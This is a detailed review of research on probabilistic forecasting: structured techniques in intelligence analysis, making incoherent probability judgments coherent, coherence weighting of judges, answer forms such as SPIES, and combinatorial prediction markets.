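Intelligence agencies usually try to improve judgments while analysts are still making them. US law has required structured techniques since 2004, and one of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. Only the negative ratings count toward the total, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.

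Ignoring the positive ratings can produce odd rankings. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support a hypothesis and a fifth strongly contradicts it. That hypothesis scores −2 and ranks below one with hardly any support and one mild objection, which scores −1.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. Half, chosen at random, used it after training, while the rest worked however they liked. All read about a detainee from a fictional region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned how common each of twelve traits was in each tribe, and which traits the detainee had. They then gave the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe.

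Mandel and colleagues could calculate the answers to this problem instead of waiting for an outcome. If the traits are independent of one another within each tribe, Bayes's theorem gives 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The researchers measured error as the average absolute difference from these answers.

The technique improved neither coherence nor accuracy. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% for analysts who worked in their own way and 177% for those who used the technique. The average error was 0.21 without the technique and 0.26 with it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

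When the same analysts judged only whether the detainee came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their totals were much closer to 100%, at 98% without the technique and 95% with it. As support theory predicts, dividing the possibilities more finely moved the totals further from 100%. How much coherentizing can improve forecasts therefore depends heavily on how many possibilities the question lists.

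The technique did help analysts recognise useful evidence. Their ratings of the traits correlated at 0.68 with a standard measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But analysts who rated the traits well were hardly more accurate about the tribes. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the technique encourages people to compare hypotheses one piece of evidence at a time, then gives them a poor rule for combining the evidence. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024) also suggests putting the hypotheses in the rows of the table instead of the columns.

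### Where the 61% came from

Mandel and colleagues then coherentized each analyst's four probabilities by projection, which lowered the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging all 50 coherentized sets lowered it further to 0.09, for a total reduction of 61%. Coherentizing accounts for a little more than half of that reduction.

The split between averaging and coherentizing would be similar if averaging came first. Pettigrew's result on averaging and squared-distance repair implies that the final numbers would be the same in either order, except where projection stops a number at zero. The raw averages for the four tribes would have totaled about 166%, so their average error would have been at least 0.16. Averaging alone could therefore have removed at most about 30% of the original error, and coherentizing would have had to remove the rest.

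The guarantee behind projection doesn't cover absolute error, so the 35% cut wasn't certain in advance. However, the cut didn't require any knowledge of the case. Mandel and colleagues also generated random probabilities between 0 and 100% for each tribe and made them coherent.

| Stage | Error of analysts | Error of random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Coherentized | 0.15 | 0.21 |
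| Coherentized and averaged | 0.09 | about 0.13 |
| Total reduction | 61% | about 59% |

By symmetry, the average of a great many coherentized random sets is 25% for each tribe, which gives the last random error of about 0.13. Coherentizing alone cut the random error by 36%, almost exactly the same proportion as for the analysts. Both sets of numbers added up to far more than 100%, and bringing the totals down to 100% reduced the error even when the numbers were random.

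The analysts' judgments were poor. An analyst who answered 25% for every tribe would have been more accurate than the average analyst was after coherentization. One who ignored all twelve traits and gave the tribes' population shares would have had an error of about 0.10, close to that of the pooled judgment of all 50 analysts.

The analysts' judgments did contain some useful information, though. When Mandel and colleagues ranked the four tribes by probability, averaging more analysts' judgments brought the ranking closer to the correct one, while averaging random numbers did not. This improvement must have come from combining analysts' judgments rather than from coherentizing, which subtracts the same amount from each of an analyst's numbers and so leaves their order unchanged. Averaging just three analysts' judgments gave most of the reduction in error that averaging larger groups did.

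Coherentizing removed nearly all of the gap between the two groups, reducing the difference in error to 0.01, so the technique's apparent harm came mainly from inflated probability totals. Giving more weight to coherent analysts did not improve accuracy further, although it had in earlier work on general-knowledge questions.

Dividing each number by the total worked slightly better than projection, with an error of 0.13 instead of 0.15. Division shrinks the differences between an analyst's four numbers, whereas projection usually preserves them. Many of those differences were noise here, but if the analysts had known which tribe was likely, shrinking them could have increased the error. Mandel and colleagues warn against choosing a method on this evidence, because all 50 analysts worked on the same problem with the same four correct answers.

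### More intelligence puzzles, and the trouble with realism

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared Analysis of Competing Hypotheses with a method that breaks a judgment into the parts that Bayes's theorem combines. Neither method improved accuracy, and Analysis of Competing Hypotheses made the probabilities less coherent. Repairs made to the probabilities afterwards, including coherentizing and averaging, produced large gains in accuracy.

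In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), mock analysts judged three hypotheses before and after using a structured technique. Their pooled judgments were more accurate before they used it, and the difference grew with the number of people in the pool. An analyst therefore can't assume that the benefits of a structured technique and a later statistical correction will add up, because the technique may damage information that the correction can't recover.

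Double counting caused some of the damage. Participants who used the technique tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, even more so when the researchers made the overlap easier to notice. Coherentizing doesn't correct this mistake, because three probabilities can add up to 100% even when the forecaster has counted the same clue twice.

As in the experiment with the tribes, participants received precise numerical evidence, which let the researchers calculate a correct answer. Karvetski and Mandel gave a more realistic task to 227 Canadian graduates, who had to decide whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using informants of varying reliability and evidence described in words such as "likely". Analysis of Competing Hypotheses again failed to make judgments more coherent. But the added realism meant there was no objective answer, so accuracy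 could not be measured.

Supporters of the technique can object that puzzles with tidy numbers are a poor test of its value in practice. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why it should help with murkier problems when it fails on easy ones. The same objection applies to coherentizing, where it is harder to answer. In the puzzle, the detainee had to belong to one of the four tribes, but Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that real intelligence work often lacks a complete list of hypotheses. When the list is incomplete, forcing the listed probabilities to add up to 100% can make them less accurate.

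## Are coherent judges better informed?

Judges who contradict themselves less tend to be more accurate, but the link is modest. It weakens when the questions are laid out in a way that lets people be coherent without knowing the answers.

### Why early studies missed the link

Between 1987 and 1994, Wright, Ayton and others measured coherence and accuracy in the same people and found no consistent correlation at any level of expertise. In 1994 Wright and colleagues concluded that a judge's coherence might not predict accuracy at all.

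Collins and colleagues object that these studies had too few participants. If the true correlation is 0.20, for example, researchers need about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

They also object that the studies scored coherence and accuracy differently. The accuracy score squared the errors, so overestimates and underestimates both counted. The coherence score averaged the raw errors, so opposite errors cancelled out. Suppose a judge's answers to one question and its opposite total 120%, and the answers to the next pair total 80%. This judge gets the same perfect coherence score as someone whose answers total 100% both times, so the score is unlikely to predict which of them is more accurate.

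Even with better scoring, there is reason to expect a weak correlation. Suppose a judge's belief about an event differs from the true probability by *b*, and each answer also contains independent random error with standard deviation *s*. When the judge assesses the event and its opposite, the mistaken belief raises one answer and lowers the other by the same amount, so only the random error moves the total away from 100%. But both kinds of error make the answers less accurate, since the expected squared distance between each answer and the true probability is *b*² + *s*².

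If judges differ only in random error, the noisier ones are both less coherent and less accurate, even if all the judges know the same amount. If they differ mainly in how mistaken their beliefs are, coherence is a weak predictor of accuracy. For example, a judge with a belief error of 0.30 and a random error of 0.10 has an expected squared error of 0.10, while a judge with a belief error of 0.10 and a random error of 0.20 has an expected squared error of 0.05. The second judge's probability totals stray twice as far from 100%, but the expected squared error is half as large.

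The link is even harder to detect when researchers score forecasts against outcomes, because luck affects the scores. Over 20 events that each have a 50% chance of happening, luck alone could easily reverse the ranking of these two judges.

### Superforecasters and a test of coherence

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, later looked for the link among people with very different levels of skill. They compared superforecasters with regular forecasters and with undergraduates who had no forecasting experience. The superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of participants in each year of a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and the regular forecasters came from the same tournaments. A research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored the tournaments, which drew thousands of people.

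One survey gave 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates five problems that require Bayes's theorem. In one of them, 10 of every 1,000 engine parts are cracked. A screening device flags 9 of the 10 cracked parts and 10 of the 990 sound ones, so a flagged part has a 9 in 19 chance (47%) of being cracked. The table shows the share of each group that came within one percentage point of the correct answer.

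| Problem | Correct answer | Superforecasters who solved it | Regular forecasters who solved it | Undergraduates who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked engine part | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Ball drawn from one of two urns | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer after a positive scan | 8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cookie taken from one of two jars | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV after a positive test | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

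Superforecasters did better on every problem because more of them knew or applied the theorem. Those who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as people in the other groups who got it wrong.

These problems measure whether an answer agrees with the numbers in the question, not whether a person's own forecasts contradict each other. The groups also differed in other ways, since superforecasters worked in teams, while the regular forecasters worked alone and had no training in probability. The comparison therefore shows that very accurate forecasters handle probability well, but not that selecting people for that skill would produce very accurate forecasts.

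Intelligence could explain part of the link between coherence and accuracy, since it helps with both. Mellers and colleagues cite a study of college students by Weaver and Stewart in which intelligence correlated at 0.17 with accuracy and 0.28 with coherence. If intelligence were the only thing connecting them, coherence and accuracy would correlate at only about 0.17 × 0.28 = 0.05. Collins and colleagues cite the study as evidence of a link, while Mellers and colleagues list it among those that found a weak one, and a small positive correlation fits both descriptions.

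*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduces the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. One rule is that an event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December of the same year. In three forecasting tournaments with rewards, people with higher scores were more accurate. Their scores also predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure the researchers collected.

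Ho and Budescu found a correlation of 0.41 between coherence and accuracy among 243 forecasters on the public platform Good Judgment Open. Coherence scores accounted for about 17% of the variation in accuracy, and they correlated with accuracy more strongly than did scores on tests of numeracy or of resisting intuitive but wrong answers. People's coherence scores were also fairly stable, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.76 between versions of the test taken a week apart. Combining forecasts from only the most coherent people was more accurate than any other method based on forecasters' characteristics, and second best among all the methods Ho and Budescu tried.

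### Is incoherence harmless?

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argued in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016) that incoherence often does people no harm. Part of their case, as Mellers and colleagues summarise it, is that artificial laboratory tasks are a poor measure of good judgment because participants may be bored and the setting is unfamiliar. Defenders of coherence tests reply that experienced professionals make the same mistakes in work their reputations depend on.

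That reply suggests the mistakes aren't just a product of boredom, but it doesn't show that contradictions are harmful in themselves. Suppose a doctor knows that a woman with breast cancer has an 80% chance of a positive scan, and wrongly concludes that a woman with a positive scan has an 80% chance of cancer. In the survey problem, the correct figure is about 8%. The doctor's mistake could lead to needless treatment. Changing the doctor's other probabilities to agree with the 80% would remove the contradiction, but it wouldn't help the patient because the estimate of cancer would still be wrong.

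Theory also gives some support to the view that incoherence is harmless. When a contradiction is mild, projection guarantees only a tiny gain in accuracy. Outside experiments, few people meet an opponent ready to exploit their contradictions with a Dutch book, and many decisions depend on only one of the two conflicting probabilities.

However, incoherence can be useful to an analyst even if it does not itself make forecasts less accurate, because coherence weighting requires only that people who know less contradict themselves more often.

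### Giving coherent judges more weight

To weight judges by coherence, an analyst first projects each judge's answers onto the nearest coherent set and records the distance they move, *d*. One common formula gives each judge a weight of

*w* = *e*^(−*βd*),

where *e* is about 2.718 and *β* sets how heavily the analyst penalises incoherence. The combined forecast is the sum of each judge's repaired forecast times that judge's weight, divided by the sum of the weights. If *β* is zero, everyone counts equally.

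The following example uses a topic from *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013). Three judges give the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one or the other. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two. The weights are calculated with *β* = 10.

| Judge | Armstrong | Aldrin | Either | Armstrong after projection | Distance moved | Weight |
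|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 100% | 95% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 40% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.03 |

Judge 2's first two answers total 110%, 30 points more than the third. Projection divides the gap equally, lowering the first two answers by 10 points each and raising the third by 10. The distance is √(3 × 0.1²), or about 0.17.

The plain average of the repaired answers gives Armstrong 55%, while the weighted average gives him 86%. The weighted average falls to 59% with *β* = 1 and rises to 95% with *β* = 100, which gives Judge 1 nearly all the weight.

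Collins and colleagues compared this formula with two others. One gives the least coherent judge no weight and weights the rest in proportion to how much more coherent they are. In a group of two, it uses only the more coherent judge. The other uses only the judges' ranks, so the second most coherent judge gets half the weight of the first, however much their coherence differs. In the example, these formulas give Armstrong 80% and 69% when *β* is 1. Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential formula because it behaves more predictably and lets the analyst apply a mild penalty.

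All three formulas can make a forecast worse. If Judge 1 had been equally certain of Aldrin, giving 5%, 95% and 100%, the weight would have been the same. The plain average for Armstrong would then have been 25%, and the exponential formula with *β* = 10 would have lowered it to 12%.

### How much weighting improves accuracy

Karvetski and colleagues tested the method on 58 psychology students, who judged four related statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. The statements about the moon landing, for instance, were that Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he was not, that Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Making each student's answers coherent and giving more weight to the more coherent students improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average.

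Collins and colleagues reanalysed the data to separate the effect of weighting from that of coherentizing, using absolute error as their measure. Plain averaging can't reduce absolute error on factual questions because the correct probability is always 0 or 1, so one judge's overestimate never offsets another's underestimate. Weighting still cut the error by up to 21.4%.

That figure is the best result from many combinations of formula, penalty and group size. It came from simulated groups of 100 judges, which Collins and colleagues created by repeatedly drawing from the same few students. They ran 1,000 simulations for each condition, so the averages are very precise for these students, but they don't show how well the method would work with different people.

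Collins and colleagues also reanalysed four experiments by Wu and colleagues (2017), in which 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two species of turtle on a fictional island. The species looked identical but differed in how often they had each form of two genes. Half the participants learned how common each species was and how often each species had each form of a gene. They had to work out how common each form was overall and how likely a turtle with that form was to belong to a particular species. The other half learned the second set of probabilities and had to work out the first.

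Suppose 70% of the turtles belong to the first species, and a form of a gene occurs in 20% of the first species and 60% of the second. Its overall frequency is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 32%, and a turtle with that form has a 0.14 / 0.32 = 44% chance of belonging to the first species. Here weighting by coherence cut the absolute error by up to 38.0%.

Collins and colleagues distinguish two reasons why weighting works. In the turtle task, coherence has a causal role, because people reach the correct answer by applying the rules of probability. Anyone who uses the given numbers and answers coherently must be right. In the general-knowledge task, coherence has a diagnostic role, because it helps identify people who already know the answer.

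The larger improvement on the turtle task is weaker evidence that coherent judges know more about the world, because coherence and accuracy were nearly the same thing on that task. Weighting failed to help with the 50 British intelligence analysts, possibly because the coherence measure checked only whether their four probabilities totalled 100%, which an analyst could manage without combining the evidence correctly.

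Forecasting probably involves both mechanisms. A good forecaster needs to know what is likely to influence an event and how to combine those influences into a probability.

### Judges who answer 50% to everything

Many people say 50% when they mean they don't know. If an analyst checks only opposites, a judge who always says 50% gets the highest possible weight. In the moon example, however, 50% for Armstrong, 50% for Aldrin and 50% for either man is incoherent, because the last figure should be 100%. The distance to the nearest coherent set is 0.29, so this judge's weight would be about 0.06 with *β* = 10. Karvetski and colleagues found that weighting worked better when they left out the check on opposites.

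That solution doesn't work for the turtles, because answering 50% to everything satisfies Bayes's theorem. Four of the 2,858 participants did this, and their average error was about 0.25. Even so few had a noticeable effect on large groups when the penalty for incoherence was severe. For participants who started from the species' frequencies, groups of 100 were slightly less accurate than groups of 25.

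Larger groups are more likely to include one of these people. If the participants were evenly divided among the experiments and conditions, each condition had about 357 people. One person who always answered 50% would appear in about 7% of groups of 25 and 24% of groups of 100. With a severe penalty, that person could largely determine the combined answer if nobody else in the group was coherent. The weighted average was still more accurate than the plain one, but adding judges no longer helped.

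Collins and colleagues suggest removing people who give the same answer to every question, although 50% is sometimes a reasonable answer. They also suggest asking questions more than once or letting people skip questions they can't answer. These methods may still miss judges who are confident but mistaken, because such judges can be as coherent as experts and will usually repeat their wrong answers.

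### Coherence on one topic and accuracy on another

When Collins and colleagues weighted the students' answers on each general-knowledge topic by their coherence on the other 59, accuracy improved much less, and less consistently, than when the weights came from the same topic. Testing people's coherence once may therefore not be enough to identify whom to trust on every subject. This makes sense if coherence mainly reflects who knows a particular fact, because knowing who walked on the moon first is weak evidence that someone knows the answer to an unrelated question.

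On the turtle task, coherence on one type of estimate better predicted accuracy on another, because both required the same understanding of Bayes's theorem. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that weighting judgments by coherence helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones.

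These results do not necessarily conflict with those from Good Judgment Open, where coherence on a separate test had a 0.41 correlation with accuracy on real events. That test directly measured understanding of probability, which forecasters use on many different questions. In the general-knowledge experiment, the weights depended partly on which facts each student happened to know.

### Spreading related questions apart

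Karvetski and colleagues presented the related statements in two ways. In one experiment, 30 students judged one statement from each topic before returning to the topics for the next statement. In the other, 28 students judged all four statements about a topic in a row.

Weighting worked better when related statements were spaced apart than when they were grouped together. In simulated groups of two students, it beat the plain average more than 82% of the time with spaced statements and more than 59% of the time with grouped ones. The weighted average won in every simulation once groups reached 11 students with spaced statements, or 27 with grouped ones. When the weights came from other topics, grouping the statements removed almost all of the benefit of weighting.

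A simple calculation shows why spacing could matter. Suppose 20 of 100 judges know an answer and are always coherent. If the questions are far apart, perhaps only 10% of the other 80 are coherent by chance. That makes 28 coherent judges, 71% of whom know the answer. If the questions are side by side and 60% of the others are coherent, only 29% of the coherent judges know the answer. If an answer form makes everyone coherent, the figure falls to 20%, the same as for the whole group, so coherence no longer helps identify the judges who know. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes a similar limit for leading AI agents, which fail simple coherence checks so rarely that the checks catch only very bad forecasters.

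However, the experiments don't show that spacing produces better answers overall. The reported gains compare weighted and unweighted averages within the same layout, not the students' accuracy across layouts before weighting. If the unweighted error were 0.40 with spaced questions and 0.30 with grouped ones, even the largest reported reduction, 21.4%, would only lower the spaced error to about 0.31, still slightly worse than the unweighted grouped answers.

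The two layouts were also tested in separate experiments with different students. With 30 people in one and 28 in the other, researchers could reliably detect only a large difference in individual accuracy, about three quarters of a standard deviation. Differences between the students could also explain some of the difference in how well weighting worked.

Collins and colleagues recommend arranging the questions according to why coherence matters in the task. If people need the rules of probability to work out the answer, the arrangement should make those rules as easy as possible to apply. If the analyst wants to identify who already knows the answer, related questions should be far apart so that people who are guessing contradict themselves. This reason for separating the questions doesn't apply when there is only one judge, because weighting requires several judges.

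## Do answer forms that accept only coherent numbers help?

Answer forms that accept only coherent numbers prevent contradictory answers, but there is little evidence that they make individual forecasts more accurate. The best-known form made people's estimates look less overconfident in three experiments, but later studies found that filling it in usually makes people more confident. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to answer the same questions either on such a form or freely, with an analyst then making the free answers coherent. That comparison would settle whether the forms help.

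### What each form does to an incoherent judge

The simplest hard constraint is a list of boxes that must total 100% before the judge can continue. A judge who would otherwise give three candidates 50%, 40% and 30% has to remove 20 percentage points but can choose which numbers to cut. Someone who works down the list will keep the first two numbers and cut the third to 10%. The linked slider is the two-option version of this form.

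With ratio questions, the judge states how many times more likely one possibility is than another, and the analyst calculates probabilities from the answers. If this judge thinks the three candidates' chances are in the ratio 5 to 4 to 3, the calculated probabilities are 42%, 33% and 25%. Dividing the original numbers by their total has the same effect.

The table shows the total squared error of each set of answers, with projection for comparison.

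| Answers for A, B and C | Source | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 30% | Free answers | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | Forced total, last answer cut | 0.42 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| 42%, 33%, 25% | Ratio questions | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 43%, 33%, 23% | Projection | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Projection is the only method that scores better than the unconstrained answers no matter who wins. Lowering the last answer, C's, improves the score by 0.08 if A or B wins and worsens it by 0.32 if C wins, so it helps on average only if C's true chance is below 20%. The order of the boxes therefore matters, just as the order of the questions matters with a linked slider.

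Two ratios are enough to determine the probabilities of three possible outcomes, and two ratios can't contradict each other. If the analyst also asks for the third ratio, the judge's answers can be inconsistent. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair‐wise Comparisons* describes a method in which judges compare pairs of outcomes, and the analyst puts the ratios in a grid and takes the geometric mean of each row. Suppose a judge considers A twice as likely as B and B twice as likely as C, but A only three times as likely as C. The first two answers imply that A is four times as likely as C. The row means are 1.82, 1.00 and 0.55, and dividing each by their total gives coherent probabilities of 54%, 30% and 16%. The analyst can still see from the original ratios that the judge's answers were inconsistent.

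A market can require its prices to be coherent without requiring the same of any trader's judgments. This is more like repairing incoherent judgments than making each forecaster give numbers that add up to a set total.

### Spreading 100% over every possible answer

When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true value, usually far fewer than 90% of the ranges do. This kind of overconfidence is called overprecision. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) tested a form called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES. The form divides all possible values into intervals, and the judge gives each interval a probability so that the total is exactly 100%. The researchers then calculated a 90% range from the answers, starting with the most likely interval and adding its neighbours.

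| What people estimated | Participants | Directly stated 90% ranges that contained the answer | Ranges from the form that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Year of each president's first election | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The form did better every time, but it came close to 90% only in the first experiment. The largest difference came from the second experiment, which had a small comparison group of 24 people who stated their ranges directly.

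The ranges from the form were also wider, averaging 32 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 24 in the first experiment and 36 years instead of 18 in the third. A wider range is more likely to contain the answer, so a higher hit rate doesn't mean people knew more. In all three experiments, the midpoints of the ranges from the form were no closer to the truth than those of directly stated ranges.

Wider ranges only partly explain the form's advantage. In the first experiment, participants also gave separate upper and lower limits, each with 95% confidence. Those ranges averaged 33 degrees, slightly wider than the ranges from the form, but contained the answer only 74% of the time. A few people with very wide ranges had raised the average, while the form widened ranges more evenly.

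The form also seemed to change how people made later estimates. In the third experiment, people who had already used the form stated ranges averaging 21 years, compared with 16 for people who had not. But Haran, in *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, found this effect only under some conditions. In one experiment, it appeared when people had seen the values they were estimating for a moderate time, but not when they had seen them very briefly or for very long. Other researchers later tried to reproduce the effect and failed.

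### Was it the total or the full list?

Haran and colleagues suggested that the form might work both because it makes people consider values they would otherwise overlook and because the 100% limit stops them from overstating every probability. Everyone who used the form saw the full list and had to reach 100%, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

Another possible explanation is that people put a few percent in intervals they consider impossible, simply because the form has boxes for them. This would widen the calculated range even if nobody had become less confident.

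In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) tested the form in ten preregistered studies, expecting it to reduce overconfidence. Participants predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Some then used the form, spreading 100% over all the possible outcomes, while others stated a range or did neither. Everyone then rated their confidence in their prediction on the same scales, so the form could not affect how the researchers measured confidence.

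In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their predictions were within five points of the actual score 38% of the time, but on average they gave themselves a 61% chance of being that close. Fans who spread 100% over the possible scores rated that chance about four percentage points higher than fans who did not. Across the nine studies with such a comparison group, this answer form raised confidence on the great majority of questions. The few decreases all came from one study, and none was statistically significant.

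An increase of this size can matter. If an event happens 38% of the time, raising every forecast of it from 58% to 62% worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.018. By comparison, when forecasts for an event and its opposite total 120%, projecting them guarantees an improvement of 0.01.

Hu and Simmons also separated the effect of seeing the list from the effect of allocating probabilities. In their last three studies, some people only ticked the ranges they thought possible. In two of these studies, another group ticked ranges and then spread 100% over the whole list. The table shows how much each task changed people's stated chance of being right, compared with no task.

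| Task | Study 8 | Study 9 | Study 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick the possible ranges | −1.8 points | +2.7 points | +1.7 points |
| Spread 100% over all ranges | +2.3 points | +5.4 points | +5.2 points |
| Tick, then spread 100% | not tested | +5.3 points | +4.7 points |

None of the changes from ticking alone was statistically significant, but all the changes from spreading 100% were significant in studies 9 and 10. Looking at the whole list therefore doesn't seem to make people more confident. Hu and Simmons think allocating probabilities does, because people put most of the probability near their own prediction and then take this as confirmation.

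More than 60% of the people who did both tasks gave some probability to ranges they had just left unticked. This supports the idea that the form itself widens the calculated ranges. In most of the studies where Hu and Simmons could check, they reproduced the wider ranges Haran and colleagues had found, even though confidence in the predictions usually rose.

The form may still be useful for obtaining ranges. People who use a forecast see the distribution but never the later confidence rating, so a range that contains the answer more often helps them however confident the judge feels. But this doesn't show that the individual probabilities are more accurate. In a study of about 1,800 people, those who filled in the form before making their prediction were no more accurate than those who never saw it.

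These studies used online volunteers, and the increase in confidence shrank as people answered more questions, so experts who use such forms regularly may react differently. The effect of requiring a 100% total is also unknown. To measure it, researchers would need a group that gives probabilities for the same list with no required total.

A layout that is hard to use could hide the benefits of requiring coherent numbers. Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, found that people entered distributions faster and more accurately with a click-and-drag chart than with the other layouts tested. Hu (2020) compared sliders with a distribution builder, in which people stack markers into columns, and recommended the builder. So if sliders don't help, that is only weak evidence against other forms with a fixed total.

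### Ratio questions

Fan and colleagues compared answers to ratio questions with answers to direct questions, using both real forecasts and events with known probabilities. Adjusting the answers afterward to make them coherent improved accuracy in every case. People were about equally overconfident with both kinds of question.

Ratio questions thus didn't remove the need for coherentizing, which could have improved the answers only if they still contained contradictions. Contradictions can remain because ratios guarantee only that the probabilities within each list total 100%, so answers to related lists can still conflict.

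Por's *Improving the assessment of subjective probabilities* is more favourable to ratios. Across four studies, direct questions generally produced the least consistent and least accurate probabilities of the methods compared. People who were less comfortable with numbers did better when they compared possibilities in pairs. In one study, more people chose to review their answers after direct questions than after paired comparisons, but the extra reviewing didn't make the answers more accurate.

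This last result counts against the idea that judges who notice a problem will rethink their answers and improve them. It also suggests that ratios help partly because they are easier to judge. Saying that rain is twice as likely as snow may take less skill than giving each a percentage. If so, ratios could help even when the analyst doesn't use them to make the probabilities total 100%.

### Markets that price related events together

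In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a probability of 60%. A combinatorial market offers contracts on many related events. An automated trader called a market maker quotes the prices and takes the other side of every bet. If its prices are incoherent, anyone can make a Dutch book against it, which traders call arbitrage.

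*Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a knockout basketball tournament in which Duke and Cornell would meet in the fifth round if both kept winning, so at most one of them can win five or more games. If the market treats the two teams separately, traders could push the price of a bet on each team winning at least five games to 60 cents. A market maker that links the two bets would lower both prices to 50 cents.

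Kroer and colleagues' method alternates between accepting bets and moving the prices to the nearest coherent set, using a measure of distance that matches the market's pricing rule. Traders can make conflicting bets, and the market maker repairs the prices afterwards. This makes the method more like coherentization than like a form that forces answers to add up to a set total, except that later traders see the repaired prices and can respond to them.

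The repair is also guaranteed to lower the total logarithmic penalty whatever the outcome, just as projection is guaranteed to lower squared error. In the Duke and Cornell example, the penalty falls from 1.43 to 1.39 if one of the teams wins at least five games, and from 1.83 to 1.39 if neither does. An experiment can therefore only measure the size of the gain and test what happens when later bets build on the repaired prices.

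Kroer and colleagues replayed 63,689 bets that people had made in a Yahoo market on the 2010 American college basketball tournament, which had 64 teams and more than nine quintillion possible sets of results. They compared three market makers:

- one that priced each variable separately, such as the number of games a team would win
- one that removed some arbitrage with fast, simple constraints
- one that added full projection to those constraints.

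Averaged over the whole replay, full projection improved the logarithmic score by a median of 3.3% compared with the simple constraints. The median gain was 2.2% on the combinations of outcomes that traders had bought.

These averages understate what projection can do, because the calculation was too slow at first. No projection finished within the 30-minute limit until 45 of the 63 games were over. From then on, the median gains were 38% for all variables and 9% for the combinations that traders had bought. The 9% is the better guide for someone who wants answers to popular questions. Both percentages come from late in the tournament, when many results were already known and little error remained.

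The two market makers that linked events performed much better than the separate markets when the researchers varied each trader's budget. Kroer and colleagues explain that information spreading through linked prices can correct bad bets. A form for a single judge can't offer this benefit of coherence.

A replay can't show how people would have traded in a coherent market. The original traders responded to Yahoo's prices and might have bet differently at other prices. The researchers also didn't know the highest price each trader would have accepted, so they drew it at random between the price paid and $1.

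*A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, describes a live market on the 2012 elections that let users construct any of millions of predictions. The market showed that the public can use such a system, but this was a case study, with no group randomly assigned to trade without the coherence constraints.

### The answer depends on how the list is cut

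Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that when people assign probabilities to a complete list of options, their answers are biased toward equal probabilities for whichever options are listed. They suggest that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Researchers call this bias partition dependence.

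Suppose a judge believes a ceasefire has a 60% chance of holding until the end of the year, and that a breakdown is equally likely in each quarter. When answering, the judge gives 70% weight to this belief and 30% weight to an equal split among the options.

| Options on the form | Ceasefire holds | Ceasefire breaks down, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Holds; breaks down | 57% | 43% |
| Holds; breaks down by June; breaks down after June | 52% | 48% |
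| Holds; breaks down in the first, second, third or fourth quarter | 48% | 52% |

Splitting the breakdown into two options raises its total probability from 43% to 48%, and splitting it into four makes it the more likely outcome, even though the judge has learned nothing new. The probabilities in each row are coherent, so you can see the contradiction only by comparing rows.

The SPIES experiments give some evidence of the same problem. In the experiment on Washington temperatures, some people saw ten main intervals and others saw twenty. Those who saw twenty spread their probability over more intervals, an average of 6.4 rather than 4.2, but not enough to make up for the intervals being narrower. The width of the final ranges therefore depended partly on how the researchers had divided the scale.

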